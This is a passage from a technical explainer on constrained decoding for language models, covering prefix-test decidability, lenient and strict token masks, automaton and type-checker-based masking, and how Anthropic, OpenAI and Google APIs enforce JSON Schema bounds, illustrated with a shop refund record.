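The conditions require c to be at least 140, so only the digits 4 to 9 may follow the 1. An SMT solver can always decide questions of this kind, in which unknown integers are only added, compared and multiplied by constants. If unknown integers can also be multiplied together, no algorithm can decide every case, although checking the finished output still takes only a few multiplications.

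Even a decidable prefix question can take too long to answer. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, showed that there are sets of texts whose members a program can recognize quickly, but for which deciding what may come next is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, build a version of the argument that applies directly to masks. Their texts consist of a logical puzzle, the sign #, and a proposed solution:

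```
x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 ; ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 # 1 1 0
```

The solution sets x1 and x2 to true and x3 to false. Both conditions hold, so the text is valid, whereas 0 1 0 would violate the first condition. A program can check a complete text in a single pass. But a prefix that ends with the # sign can be completed only if the puzzle has a solution, and deciding that is NP-complete. An exact polynomial-time prefix test would solve all such puzzles quickly, so none exists if P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

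Lin and colleagues show, under a slightly stronger assumption, that training alone cannot teach a standard model to avoid unsolvable puzzles. To generate exactly the valid texts, the model would need a number of parameters that grows faster than any polynomial in the text length, regardless of the data and computing power used to train it.

Having the model write the solution first would help here as well. The decoder could then check each condition as it appears, because a condition needs only one part that the solution makes true. This works only if the model writes both the puzzle and the solution, because if the puzzle comes from the prompt, the decoder has to search for a solution. The shop would face the same difficulty if a bank gave it a disputed amount and asked which of several hundred purchases add up to it.

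### A predicate that only finished values can decide

For some predicates no amount of computing time is enough. Let the model write a record that contains a program and a number n, and let P hold if the program halts within n steps:

```
{"program":"...","steps":n}
```

Running the program for n steps and seeing whether it has stopped always settles whether a finished record satisfies P. The prefix that contains the program and ends just before the number is completable exactly when the program halts, because some n is then large enough. An exact prefix test would thus decide for every program whether it halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so P has no exact prefix test even though its final check always works.

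The decoder could run the program and accept the prefix once the program stops, but this test would never finish for a program that loops forever. A practical test needs a time limit, and whether it accepts or rejects the prefix when time runs out, it will be wrong for some programs.

A limit on n removes the obstacle in principle. If n may be at most N, the test runs the program for N steps and accepts the prefix if the program has stopped by then. If n may have six digits, the test needs at most a million steps, which takes a fraction of a second. With 18 digits, it may need 10¹⁸ steps, or more than 30 years at a billion steps per second. The final check is no faster for a record that contains such a large n, but it runs only once, on the number the model wrote, while the prefix test has to allow for the largest number the model might write.

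Nagy and colleagues point out that it is undecidable in general whether a partial output can be completed into a valid one, even if a program can check every finished syntax tree (the structure a parser builds from a text). One of their applications restricts a model to well-typed programs in a subset of TypeScript. As with other complex type systems, no exact prefix test exists for this task, so their test is lenient and may accept prefixes that cannot be completed into well-typed programs.

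### Exact, lenient and strict tests

If an exact test doesn't exist or takes too long, the programmer has to accept errors and can choose their direction.

| Prefix test | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | The decoder blocks a token only when it has to |
| Lenient | accepts some hopeless prefixes | The decoder can run into a dead end |
| Strict | blocks some completable prefixes | The decoder can no longer return some valid values |

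A poorly designed test may make both errors. With a final check, the choice affects only how often the program returns a value and which values it can return.

A dead end is a prefix that the decoder has accepted although no continuation satisfies the predicate. Suppose that the refund comes first and that the programmer wants to avoid computing the totals. The test checks only that the amount lies between 1 and 250, that no item appears twice, and that the sum is right when the list closes. The model starts the amount with 20. None of the seven possible refunds begins with these digits, so the decoder is already in a dead end, but the test accepts the prefix. Some time later, the text reads:

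```
{"refund":205,"items":["A","B","C"
```

The list cannot close because the items cost 250 dollars, and it cannot continue because no item is left, so the mask is empty. The decoder has to report a failure or return to an earlier point and try another token. If it goes back only one item at a time, it will try every selection of items before it reaches the digit that caused the problem.

Lenient tests are common where a program can find only some errors early. For example, Graham-Lengrand's *SYSERTSKITE* proposes a refinement type checker that labels each candidate token "ill-typed" or "maybe" and can fall back on checking complete outputs at a dead end.

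For a strict test, suppose the programmer uses a quick rule to find items that add up to a given amount: take the most expensive item that still fits, subtract its price, and repeat. For 210, the rule takes C and then B, and for 250 it takes all three. For 130, it takes C, has 10 dollars left and fails, although A and B cost exactly 130. The test therefore blocks the 3 after the 1. The other six refunds remain available and every record the program returns is valid, but a customer with complaints about A and B can never get the right refund. The record will instead refund C alone or A and C, depending on the next digit drawn.

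A second weakness of some strict tests is that they can reject tokens that could lead to a valid output. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, studies models that translate sentences into graphs of their meaning. A valid graph has to meet conditions that depend on much later output. For example, a reference to "the second concept from here" requires the model to write at least two more concepts. In Zhang's test, one procedure proposes a complete ending for the prefix, and an exact checker confirms or rejects it. The test accepts a token only if it finds a confirmed ending, so it never accepts a prefix that cannot be completed. But the procedure may fail to find an ending that exists. If this happens for every candidate token, the decoder gets stuck on a prefix that it could have completed.

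To prevent this, Zhang's decoder keeps the last confirmed ending in reserve. At each step, it checks the tokens that the model ranks above the next token of the reserve and takes the first one for which it finds a new confirmed ending. That ending becomes the new reserve. If it finds none, it writes the next token of the old reserve. The decoder therefore always has a way to finish, provided it had one at the start. When Zhang tested this by withholding three quarters of the new endings, the decoder completed all 1,132 graphs, compared with 344 for a decoder without a reserve.

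The same choice arises when a solver runs out of time and returns "unknown" for a token. *AGDecode* can either reject the token, which makes the test strict, or accept it and check again later, which makes it lenient.

Both errors also occur in software for much simpler predicates. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) ran four open-source engines on the official test suite for JSON Schema, a language for describing JSON formats. The suite has 45 categories. XGrammar let some invalid values through in 38 categories and blocked some valid ones in 5. Guidance let invalid values through in 1 category and blocked valid ones in 7, but it failed to process some schemas in 25 categories, compared with 3 for XGrammar. These counts are for versions from early 2025 and may not hold for current ones. A lenient engine can still do well in practice, because the model often meets the unchecked conditions anyway.

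Whether a lenient or a strict test is better depends on the use. For refunds, a lenient test with a final check is usually safer, because it fails visibly when it reaches a dead end, while a strict test can block a refund without any visible failure. A strict test is more suitable if the program must return something and many values would be acceptable.

### Putting the length limit into the predicate

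So far, a prefix has counted as completable if the model could eventually finish it, even if the token limit would cut it off first. Collura and colleagues list fifteen methods for constrained or controlled decoding, and eight of them, including the widely used Outlines and XGrammar, don't account for how many tokens remain.

*TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) makes the length limit part of P, so the mask allows a token only if some continuation makes the whole output valid JSON of at most N tokens. To check this, the decoder compares the number of tokens left with the length of the shortest valid ending, which Zhang calls the distance to acceptance.

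Take the refund record with the items first and assume that every character is one token. The decoder has written

```
{"items":["A"
```

The shortest ending closes the list and writes a refund of 40, which takes 15 tokens including the end token. A comma would commit the model to a second item and a three-digit amount, and the shortest ending that starts with the comma takes 20 tokens. The decoder therefore allows both the bracket and the comma if it has at least 20 tokens left, but only the bracket if it has 15 to 19.

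The record is then certain to be complete, but it may be wrong. If the customer also complained about item B, the limit has removed that item from the refund. A parser would have detected a truncated record, but the shortened list satisfies the predicate. The programmer can avoid this by choosing a high enough limit. Under the same assumption, the longest valid record has 37 tokens, so a limit of 37 excludes no valid record. A limit of 32 restricts the program to refunds for a single item, and no valid record fits within a limit below 28.

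How the decoder finds the distance depends on the class of the predicate. For a finite automaton, Asadulaev solves a shortest-path problem in advance to find the fewest tokens needed to reach a valid end from each state. The resulting mask is exact, meaning that every output is valid under any token limit that permits a valid output, and no less restrictive rule has this property. In a test with tight limits, all 90 outputs were valid, compared with 3 of 90 without the rule.

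Kato and Tarashima handle nested JSON with a parser that keeps a list of the parts still to come, such as a value and two closing brackets. They calculate the minimum length of each kind of part in advance, so during generation the decoder only has to add these lengths up. The sum is an estimate, but the decoder can rely on it because an ending of that length always exists.

Zhang compared an ordinary mask with a decoder that keeps a reserve, under a limit of 68 tokens, which is enough for 90% of the reference graphs. The ordinary mask produced valid graphs for 93.5% of the sentences and scored 86.3 out of 100 for agreement with the reference. The decoder with a reserve produced valid graphs for all the sentences and scored 91.3. Almost all of the gain came from the 74 graphs that the ordinary mask had cut off.

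Including the limit in the predicate does not help if even the shortest valid output is longer than the limit, though a decoder with access to the distance can report this before it generates anything. It also does not help if generation stops for a reason the mask does not account for, such as a timeout, a lost connection or a lower token limit set by the provider.

The distance itself may also be too hard to compute. If the final check always gives an answer, a length limit makes every prefix question decidable in principle, because a program could try all of the finitely many continuations. This applies even to the record with the halting program. But the Qwen3.5 models, which Asadulaev used, have a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, so with ten tokens left there are about 10⁵⁴ sequences to try. For predicates whose distance is too hard to compute, the programmer still needs a lenient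 or strict test.

### LMQL and predicates on unfinished text

*Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) presents an early general method for deriving masks from predicates. The method is part of LMQL, a query language for programs that call language models. The programmer writes a prompt with named gaps for the model to fill and sets conditions on them, for instance that a joke has fewer than 20 words. LMQL derives a prefix test from the condition, so the programmer does not have to write one.

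To do this, LMQL evaluates the condition on the unfinished text and attaches a label to every intermediate result:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FIN | The value is final | The text of an earlier gap |
| INC | The value can only grow | The number of words so far |
| DEC | The value can only shrink | The number of words still allowed |
| VAR | The value may still change in any way | Whether the text ends with a full stop |

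Each operator has rules for combining the labels. The number of words can only grow, so once it reaches 20, the condition "fewer than 20 words" is permanently false. A condition such as "more than 10 characters" is false at first but may still become true, so the decoder must continue.

To build the mask, LMQL then works out the value and label the condition would have after each possible next token. It blocks the token if the condition would be false and final. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a gap that must contain "Stephen Hawking" and so far contains "Steph". LMQL allows only tokens that are prefixes of "en Hawking". Because this text can usually be split into tokens in several ways, LMQL searches the entire vocabulary for these prefixes.

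The paper proves that the mask never blocks a token that could begin a valid continuation. The test is therefore exact or lenient but never strict, and LMQL may have to backtrack to find a valid text. The refund example shows why the test can be lenient. Suppose the model has chosen items B and C and begun the amount with 25. The sum of 210 is final, but the amount may still change. LMQL treats the result of an equation between numbers as final only if both sides are final, so the mask does not block the 25. No number that begins with 25 equals 210, but the labels cannot express this. LMQL then prevents the amount from ending but permits further digits indefinitely.

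Newer systems have replaced LMQL's labels in two ways. For formats such as JSON, engines now compile the whole format into an automaton or a parser and compute the mask from its current state. For predicates that a programmer defines freely, ChopChop, from Nagy and colleagues, works with the set of all syntax trees that the prefix could still become. This set is usually infinite, but the system can store it as a finite structure that refers to itself. The programmer supplies functions that remove invalid trees, and the prefix passes the test if any trees remain. For the prefix "1+2" in the example with odd numbers, these functions remove every sum in which the second number is exactly 2, but keep those in which the 2 begins an odd number such as 221.

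ChopChop's approach is more precise than labels because it accounts for what the unfinished part can still become, not only whether it can change. It also takes more work, since the programmer has to write functions on sets of trees, whereas LMQL needs only the condition. This work is unnecessary for ranges and finite sets because an automaton already gives an exact answer.

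## Turning a simple predicate into a token mask, and what current APIs enforce

A finite automaton gives an exact prefix test for the range from 1 to 250. A program can build this automaton from the two bounds and convert it into masks for any model's vocabulary. Most programmers leave this work to an open-source engine or the company that hosts the model, but some of these engines and companies do not enforce numeric ranges.

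### From the range to an automaton

The decoder works on text, so the first step is to describe the valid amounts as text. A regular expression does this:

```
[1-9][0-9]?|1[0-9][0-9]|2[0-4][0-9]|250
```

Square brackets match one character from a range, the question mark makes the digit before it optional, and the vertical bar separates alternatives. The four alternatives cover 1 to 99, 100 to 199, 200 to 249, and 250. None begins with a zero or a minus sign.

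A standard algorithm turns the expression into an automaton that changes state with every character it reads. Amounts with the same possible continuations share a state, so six states are enough:

| State | Amount so far | Next digit and new state |
|---|---|---|
| S | none | 1 → A, 2 → B, 3 to 9 → C |
| A | 1 | any digit → C |
| B | 2 | 0 to 4 → C, 5 → D, 6 to 9 → E |
| C | 3 to 24 | any digit → E |
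| D | 25 | 0 → E |
| E | 26 to 250 | none |

The amount may end in any state except S. In the automaton for the whole record, a closing brace then leads to a state that allows only the end token. Every state has a path to a valid end, so the decoder cannot reach a dead end if it has enough tokens left.

### From characters to tokens

In the earlier examples, each digit was a separate token. Many vocabularies also contain multi-digit tokens such as 25 or 250, and some tokens combine a digit with punctuation. The decoder must determine which of these whole tokens to allow in each state.

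*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) solves this with a second machine, a transducer that reads tokens and outputs their characters. Composing it with the character automaton gives an automaton that reads tokens. This is equivalent to running each token's characters through the character automaton from every state. If the run gets stuck, the mask blocks the token in the starting state. Otherwise, the token leads to the state where the run ended.

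For six tokens and three of the states, the result is:

| Token | Nothing written (S) | After 2 (B) | After 25 (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 22 | blocked |
| 25 | 25 | 225 | blocked |
| 50 | 50 | 250 | blocked |
| 250 | 250 | blocked | blocked |
| 255 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| 0} | blocked | 20, record closed | 250, record closed |

During generation, the decoder only has to store the current state. The mask allows only the tokens that lead out of this state, and the sampled token determines the next state.

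Koo and colleagues prove that every token sequence this automaton accepts spells a text the regular expression accepts. The converse holds only if the vocabulary can spell every text the expression accepts. For example, if the expression describes hexadecimal numbers but the tokens cover only the digits 0 to 9, the model cannot write the numbers that contain letters.

The same amount can be tokenized in several ways. The model can write 250 as one token, as 25 and 0, as 2 and 50, or digit by digit, and the composed automaton allows all four. A simpler design would force token boundaries to match the parts of the format, but Koo and colleagues warn that this can lower output quality.

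The transducer depends only on the vocabulary, so an engine can build it once per model and reuse it for every predicate. This lets Koo and colleagues compile constraints about 7,000 times faster than Willard and Louf's earlier method, which the engine Outlines is based on. Free text can still require more than 100,000 transitions from a single state, because almost every token may follow. Koo and colleagues replace these transitions with one mask computed in advance. For nested formats, they add a stack to the automaton. A single token may have to remove several entries from the stack, since a token such as `]}` closes two levels.

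### Divisibility by 7

Suppose that the shop pays refunds in vouchers of 7 dollars, so the amount must be divisible by 7. This predicate looks harder than a range because it depends on every digit, but an automaton needs only seven states, one for each remainder. Appending the digit d to a number n gives 10n + d, so the remainder r changes to

r′ = (10r + d) mod 7

The automaton starts with r = 0 and accepts the number if r = 0 after the last digit. It accepts 210, whose remainders are 2, 0 and 0, and rejects 250, whose remainders are 2, 4 and 5.

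To enforce both predicates, the engine runs the two automata side by side. Each state of the combined automaton is a pair of states, one from each automaton, so there are at most 6 × 7 = 42. The engine must then remove every pair that cannot lead to a valid end. After the digit 2, for example, the range automaton allows a 5 because 25 is in range, and the remainder automaton allows it because 252 is divisible by 7. But neither 25 nor 250 is divisible by 7, so no amount that begins with 25 satisfies both predicates. A decoder that computed the two masks separately and allowed the tokens in both would therefore be lenient, because it would allow the 5. The combined automaton allows only 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 after the 2.

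Any predicate that a program can check can be compiled into a finite automaton if it applies to a single number in a limited range. The compiler tests each of the 250 amounts and builds an automaton that accepts those that pass. This works for prime numbers too, although no finite automaton recognizes the primes without an upper limit. The computation required grows with the size of the range.

### Bounds known only at run time

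The limit of 250 dollars comes from one customer's order, so a programmer can't hard-code it. If the limit is available before generation starts, the program can build the automaton when the request arrives. But sometimes the constraint depends on what the model has just written, such as when the refund must equal the sum of the chosen items.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, describe "decode-time grammars" for such cases. They study programs in which a model refers to something that does not exist, such as a database column or a variable that nobody declared. Their decoder works with grammar fragments that contain open slots:

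1. When generation reaches a slot, the decoder looks up the names that exist at that point.
2. It inserts them into the grammar as a list of alternatives.
3. It compiles the result into a mask and lets the model choose.
4. If the model declares a new name, the decoder adds it to the list for later slots.

In the refund record, the items slot would allow only A, B and C, so the model could not refund an item the customer never ordered. The amount slot would allow only the sum of the chosen items' prices.

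Zhang and colleagues use a counting argument to prove that compiling everything in advance cannot replace these steps if the set of possible names is unlimited. A finite collection of grammars offers only finitely many sets of candidates, but the model can declare infinitely many different sets of names. Two different sets of names must then share the same candidates, so for at least one of them the candidates include an undeclared name or leave out a declared one.

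When a fixed grammar accepted any identifier as a column name, all 90 SQL queries in one test referred to a column that was not in the database. Slots prevent such references, though the model can still choose the wrong existing column. Throughput with slots was 10.6% to 17.8% lower than with XGrammar. If a slot has no candidates, the decoder accepts any identifier, so the guarantee no longer holds there. For refunds, the program should stop with an error instead.

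A program can also infer the constraint from the code that will use the value. Glenn, Samuel and Liu (2025), in *Play by the Type Rules*, embed model calls in SQL queries. One of their queries asks a model for the age of LeBron James and compares it with a column of ages:

```
SELECT {{LLMQA('How old is Lebron James?')}} > age FROM t
```

An unconstrained model may answer "The answer is 40.", and the database would compare a sentence with a number. The system infers from the comparison that the call must return a number, fetches the matching regular expression and constrains the decoder with it. If the query compares the answer with a column of cities, the system allows only the values in that column, so the model writes "Washington DC" if the database uses that spelling rather than "Washington D.C."

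The inferred type must not be too narrow. For the condition "f() BETWEEN 60.1 AND 80.3", the system infers only that the value is a decimal number. If it also enforced the two bounds, every answer would satisfy the condition, and the query would test nothing. The mask should therefore enforce a bound from the surrounding code only when the value is required to satisfy it, not when the code is checking whether it does.

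In a test on questions about tables and text, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote queries and a 3-billion-parameter model answered the calls in them. The constraints raised accuracy by 6.6 points. The guarantee covers the answers but not the queries, and about a tenth of the queries failed with an error, for example because they named a column that did not exist.

### What Anthropic's API does with a numeric bound

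Programmers who use a hosted model send a schema with each request to the provider's API, the interface through which programs use the model. In JSON Schema, the range predicate is:

```
{"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 250}
```

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compile such schemas into constraints on decoding, but each supports a different part of the language.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the current documentation for its Claude models, lists the keywords minimum, maximum and multipleOf as unsupported, along with minimum and maximum string lengths. The API rejects a schema that contains any of them with an error. Most of the helper functions in Anthropic's SDKs, its libraries for programmers, avoid the error by rewriting the schema. The documentation uses a field with "minimum: 100" as its example, which passes through these steps:

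1. The programmer declares an integer field with a minimum of 100.
2. The helper removes the minimum, so the schema it sends asks for any integer.
3. It adds the text "{minimum: 100}" to the field's description. The description may influence the model but does not affect the mask.
4. The API compiles the simplified schema. The mask allows the model to write 40.
5. If the helper validates responses, it compares the 40 with the original minimum and rejects it. If it does not, the program receives the 40.

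Enforcement therefore depends on which function the programmer calls. In Python, the recommended function "parse" validates the response, which gives the program a sound final check. The function "transform_schema" only rewrites the schema, and the programmer must send the request and add any validation. Without that validation, the bound is only an instruction to the model.

A programmer who wants the mask to enforce the range can list the permitted values in an enum, since Anthropic supports enums of numbers. The list could contain every integer from 1 to 250, or just the seven possible totals of one or more of the three items. The API rejects schemas whose compiled grammar is too large and stops compiling after 180 seconds, so the list cannot be too long. The first request with a new schema takes longer. The API keeps compiled grammars for 24 hours after their last use, but this does not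 help much if every order needs its own list.

Even for supported keywords, the documentation names three exceptions:

- **Refusals.** If the model declines a request for safety reasons, the response may not match the schema. The HTTP status still indicates success, and only the field "stop_reason" shows the refusal.
- **Token limit.** If the output reaches the limit, it may be incomplete. The stop reason shows this too.
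- **Capitalization.** The model may return a string from an enum with different capitalization. In Anthropic's example, the schema contains "Conversation topic 3" and the output contains "Conversation Topic 3". The response completes normally, without an error or a special stop reason.

A program can detect the first two by reading the stop reason. The third is easier to miss. If the shop's schema lists "Desk lamp" and the model returns "Desk Lamp", an exact search for the returned name finds nothing. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing enum values and avoiding values that differ only in capitalization. Numeric item codes would avoid the problem.

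### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI supports minimum, maximum and multipleOf, so a programmer can send both the range and divisibility by 7 directly. It also supports regular expressions for strings and limits on the length of arrays. For fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own data, OpenAI does not support numeric bounds, multipleOf or regular expressions. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its past refunds would lose enforcement of both constraints, but it would notice, because the API returns an error for an unsupported schema in strict mode.

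The edge cases resemble Anthropic's. A refusal arrives in a separate field, and the output may be incomplete if generation reaches the token limit or a content filter stops it. OpenAI also warns that the model may invent values to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to it. The refund record's minimum amount is 1, so if a customer only asks about opening hours, no valid record can express that there is nothing to refund. The schema needs an explicit alternative for this case.

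*Structured outputs*, Google's Gemini API documentation, lists minimum, maximum and enums of numbers among the supported keywords, but not multipleOf or regular expressions. Google added the numeric bounds in an update announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. Google advises programmers to always validate values in their own code.

Google Cloud's *Structured output*, the page for business customers, also lists minimum and maximum as supported. The service ignores unsupported fields in a schema and still processes the request, so a programmer who adds "multipleOf: 7" gets a normal response that may contain 211, which is not a multiple of 7. The same page states that the response always follows the schema and that programs can use the data without post-processing, but this is true only for the supported fields.

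| Keyword in the schema | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum, maximum | error | enforced, except for fine-tuned models | enforced |
| multipleOf | error | enforced, except for fine-tuned models | ignored |

Returning an error for an unsupported keyword is safer than ignoring it, because the error forces the programmer to decide how to check the condition. An ignored keyword stays in the source code and looks like a guarantee.

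The providers also order fields differently, which affects whether the model chooses the items before it writes the amount. OpenAI follows the order of the schema. Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, so if the refund is required and the list of items is optional, the refund comes first even if the schema lists it last. Making both fields required solves this problem. Google Cloud has a separate keyword, `propertyOrdering`, for setting the order. Without it, the Python library follows the order of the schema, and in all other cases the service sorts the fields alphabetically, with required ones first, so it is better to set the order explicitly.

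### How often engines enforce real schemas

Documentation describes what an engine should do. *JSONSchemaBench*, which also supplied the test-suite results in the previous section, measured what six engines and services did with a collection of 9,558 schemas, most of them from public software projects. It distinguishes three quantities:

- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine processes without rejecting them or crashing.
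- Empirical coverage is the share for which it produces a valid output in the experiment.
- The compliance rate is the second divided by the first. It estimates how far a programmer can rely on an engine that has accepted a schema.

The open-source engines all used the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, at temperature zero. Each had 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to generate one output. The following results are for schemas with 30 to 100 fields from the code-hosting site GitHub:

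| Engine | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 74% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% |

Every engine accepted some schemas but then failed to produce valid output for them. Some of these failures were timeouts rather than invalid records. Outlines often timed out because array length limits could take it between 40 seconds and ten minutes to process. OpenAI's service accepted few schemas but almost always produced valid output for those it accepted. Its figures are not directly comparable with the others because it ran a different model.

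An engine could reach 100% compliance without enforcing every schema correctly, because the experiment generated only one output per schema and a capable model may satisfy a condition that the engine ignores. *JSONSchemaBench* therefore defines a stricter measure, true coverage, which requires the engine's constraint to allow every valid output and no invalid ones. No experiment can establish this for most schemas, because they have infinitely many valid and invalid outputs.

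These measurements also date from early 2025, but later work suggests that the gaps remain. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from documents, found that the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only a subset of JSON Schema and reject some schemas. Even when a service accepted a schema and returned valid JSON, the extracted data could be less accurate than when the schema was given in the prompt. It concludes that these modes are not yet reliable for large or deeply nested schemas. The refund record is small and flat, so this finding is little evidence of how well the modes would handle it.

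*JSONSchemaBench* gives an invented example of a mask corrupting a value. A model is about to write 89,000, but the mask blocks the comma because the format does not allow it, so the model adds another digit and writes 890000. The record is valid, but the amount is ten times too large. In the paper's actual tests, however, constraints did no harm. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 80.1% without a constraint and between 81.6% and 83.8% with one.

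*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) accordingly scores each output twice, once for conformity with the schema and once for its content. Of 23 apparent content errors, 10 were only differences in notation. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) adds that such measurements apply to the whole combination of model, prompt, decoder, schema and validator. An earlier result may not hold after any of these parts is replaced.

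### Conditions that a schema cannot express

Even an engine that enforced all of JSON Schema would not enforce the stricter refund predicate, because the schema language has no keyword for "equals the sum of". Programmers usually write such conditions as ordinary code, for instance in Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models, points out that these validators have no counterpart in JSON Schema and concludes that decoding cannot enforce them. That is true of the providers' APIs, which accept only a schema, but a programmer who controls the decoder can enforce the sum with a mask.

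With a hosted model, the programmer can sometimes translate the condition into a finite list. For the order of three items, the schema could list the seven possible selections as alternatives, and the program could look up the price of the one the model chooses. With 30 items, there are too many selections to list, so the program has to check the sum after generation.

### What the programmer has to trust

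A decoder without a final check is sound only if several pieces of software work correctly, and each can fail in its own way.

The first is the compiler that turns the schema into a grammar. A common mistake concerns alternatives. Suppose that an engine inserts the regular expression for the amount into the expression for the end of the record without putting parentheses around it:

```
"refund":[1-9][0-9]?|1[0-9][0-9]|2[0-4][0-9]|250}
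```

The vertical bar now separates the whole line into four alternatives. The first is a refund of up to 99 dollars without a closing brace, and the second is a bare number such as 150 without a field name. Zhang and colleagues describe the same error for slots and prevent it by always adding parentheses. They also escape special characters, because otherwise the quotation mark in an item such as a 27" monitor would end the item's name in the grammar too early. They prove that with both precautions a slot accepts its candidates and nothing else.

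That proof covers the grammar, but the mask comes from an engine that interprets the grammar. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the engine gives the grammar the same meaning it has in the proof. They tested this assumption on the constructs they use, including deliberately awkward names, but did not prove it.

Some errors come from the schema itself. In JSON Schema, the keyword "minimum" applies only to numbers, so if the programmer doesn't declare the type, the text "a lot" satisfies the range from 1 to 250. A field that is not listed as required may be missing. A regular expression can match any part of a string unless the programmer marks the beginning and end, so a text field that uses the refund expression would also accept "-9999".

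Converting characters to tokens can also introduce errors. After the digit 2, a decoder that checked only the first character of each token would allow the token 55, because a 5 may follow, and the amount would become 255. A similar error occurs if someone replaces the model but the decoder keeps using the old model's vocabulary, since the same token number may now stand for different text.

Finally, the grammar has to agree with the parser of the application that reads the record. JSON permits 2.5e2 as another way to write 250, and JSON Schema counts it as an integer, but many parsers turn it into a decimal number that the payment program may not accept. The regular expression for the refund avoids this by allowing only digits. Repeated fields are more dangerous, because if a record contains "refund":210 and later "refund":2100, some parsers keep the first value and others the last. A grammar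 with a fixed set of fields prevents this. If the grammar is less strict, the program should pass on the parsed record it checked, not the original text, which another program might parse differently.

The application's types can also diverge from the schema. In an example from OpenAI, a TypeScript program parses the response and declares that the result has the type "Solution". This declaration checks nothing at run time and is correct only while the schema and the type match, so OpenAI recommends generating one from the other. If the shop lowers its limit to 200 dollars in the program but not in the schema, the mask still allows 250, and the compiler reports no error.

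A final check written against the application's own types catches errors that let invalid records through, but not errors that block valid ones. If the shop runs the decoder on its own computers, it can look for both kinds by feeding amounts to the compiled automaton, without running the model. The automaton should accept each number from 1 to 250, in every tokenization the vocabulary allows, and reject 0, 251, 255, 2500, −5 and 007. A hosted API does not expose its masks, so the shop can only send test complaints whose correct refunds it knows and see whether the model ever returns them.

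## Using a type checker or solver during decoding

An automaton is enough to constrain a refund record because the record has a fixed shape and its conditions concern a few short fields. A generated program is harder to constrain. Whether the call `parseInt(num)` is correct depends on the type of `num`, which the model may have declared many lines earlier, and whether a division is safe depends on the values the divisor can take. Several research systems, nearly all of them for generated code, therefore run a type checker or a solver during decoding to check each token the model proposes.

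### SRI's proposal for refinement types

The most direct attempt is SYSERTSKITE, a 2024 proposal from the research institute SRI International. The model receives the task as a prompt, and an incremental type checker receives it as a refinement type. While the model writes, the checker uses an SMT solver to remove tokens that cannot lead to a value of this type. It can also rank promising tokens higher.

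Graham-Lengrand illustrates the idea with a task that has only one correct answer. Two variables, x and count, start at 0, and the model must write a sequence of instructions that brings count to 1,000. Only two instructions exist. Both replace x by hash(x) and add 1 to count, but evenHash crashes if x is odd and oddHash crashes if x is even. In the notation of refinement types:

```
evenHash : {s : State | s.x is even} → {t : State | t.x = hash(s.x) and t.count = s.count + 1}
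oddHash  : {s : State | s.x is odd}  → {t : State | t.x = hash(s.x) and t.count = s.count + 1}
```

The first instruction must be evenHash because 0 is even. The second depends on whether hash(0) is even, the third on whether hash(hash(0)) is even, and so on. A model that cannot compute the hash has to guess, and its chance of getting the whole sequence right is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With the checker, the mask allows only one instruction at each step, so the model writes the correct sequence without computing the hash.

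This is an extreme case because the checker alone determines every token. Graham-Lengrand acknowledges that a model with a code interpreter can also solve the task, but says this approach fails on a slightly different version that requires symbolic reasoning.

The poster reports no experiments. Graham-Lengrand's talk abstract on the same idea, *Syntax-Guided Synthesis (SyGuS) with LLM and Predicate Sub-Typing*, also describes only a proposal, and SRI does not appear to have published results since. The experimental evidence comes from other systems, most of which enforce weaker predicates.

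### Type-constrained decoding for TypeScript

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces ordinary types such as number and string in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types. In programs the models wrote without constraints, an average of 94% of compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, so a grammar alone can prevent few compilation errors.

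In one of their examples, the model has written:

```
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` expects a string, but `num` is a number. Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B continued `parseInt(num` with a comma and a second argument, which is grammatical but does not compile. The prefix can still be completed correctly, because `num.toString()` is a string. The decoder must check whether such a continuation exists.

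Mündler and colleagues build what they call a prefix automaton. It reads the program character by character, and each state records the variables declared so far, their types, and the type required at the current position. The number of possible states is unlimited, so the implementation creates them as needed. Every state the automaton can reach leads to at least one complete, well-typed program.

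To maintain this property, the decoder searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. In the example, the search runs as follows:

1. The expression num has the type number, but the position requires a string.
2. Numbers have a member toString, whose type is "function without arguments that returns a string".
3. Calling this function gives a string, so the search succeeds and the decoder allows `.toString`.

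Such a search might never end. Every function in TypeScript has a member valueOf, a function that returns the original function, so each use of it produces a more complex type. The search therefore skips types more complex than both the starting type and the required type, unless they contain a basic type it has not yet explored. Mündler and colleagues prove that every prefix the prefix test accepts can be completed, but the test may block a well-typed program that needs one of the skipped types.

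The implementation also requires some type annotations that are optional in TypeScript, and it covers only part of the language. It has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with more than 427,000 in the official compiler.

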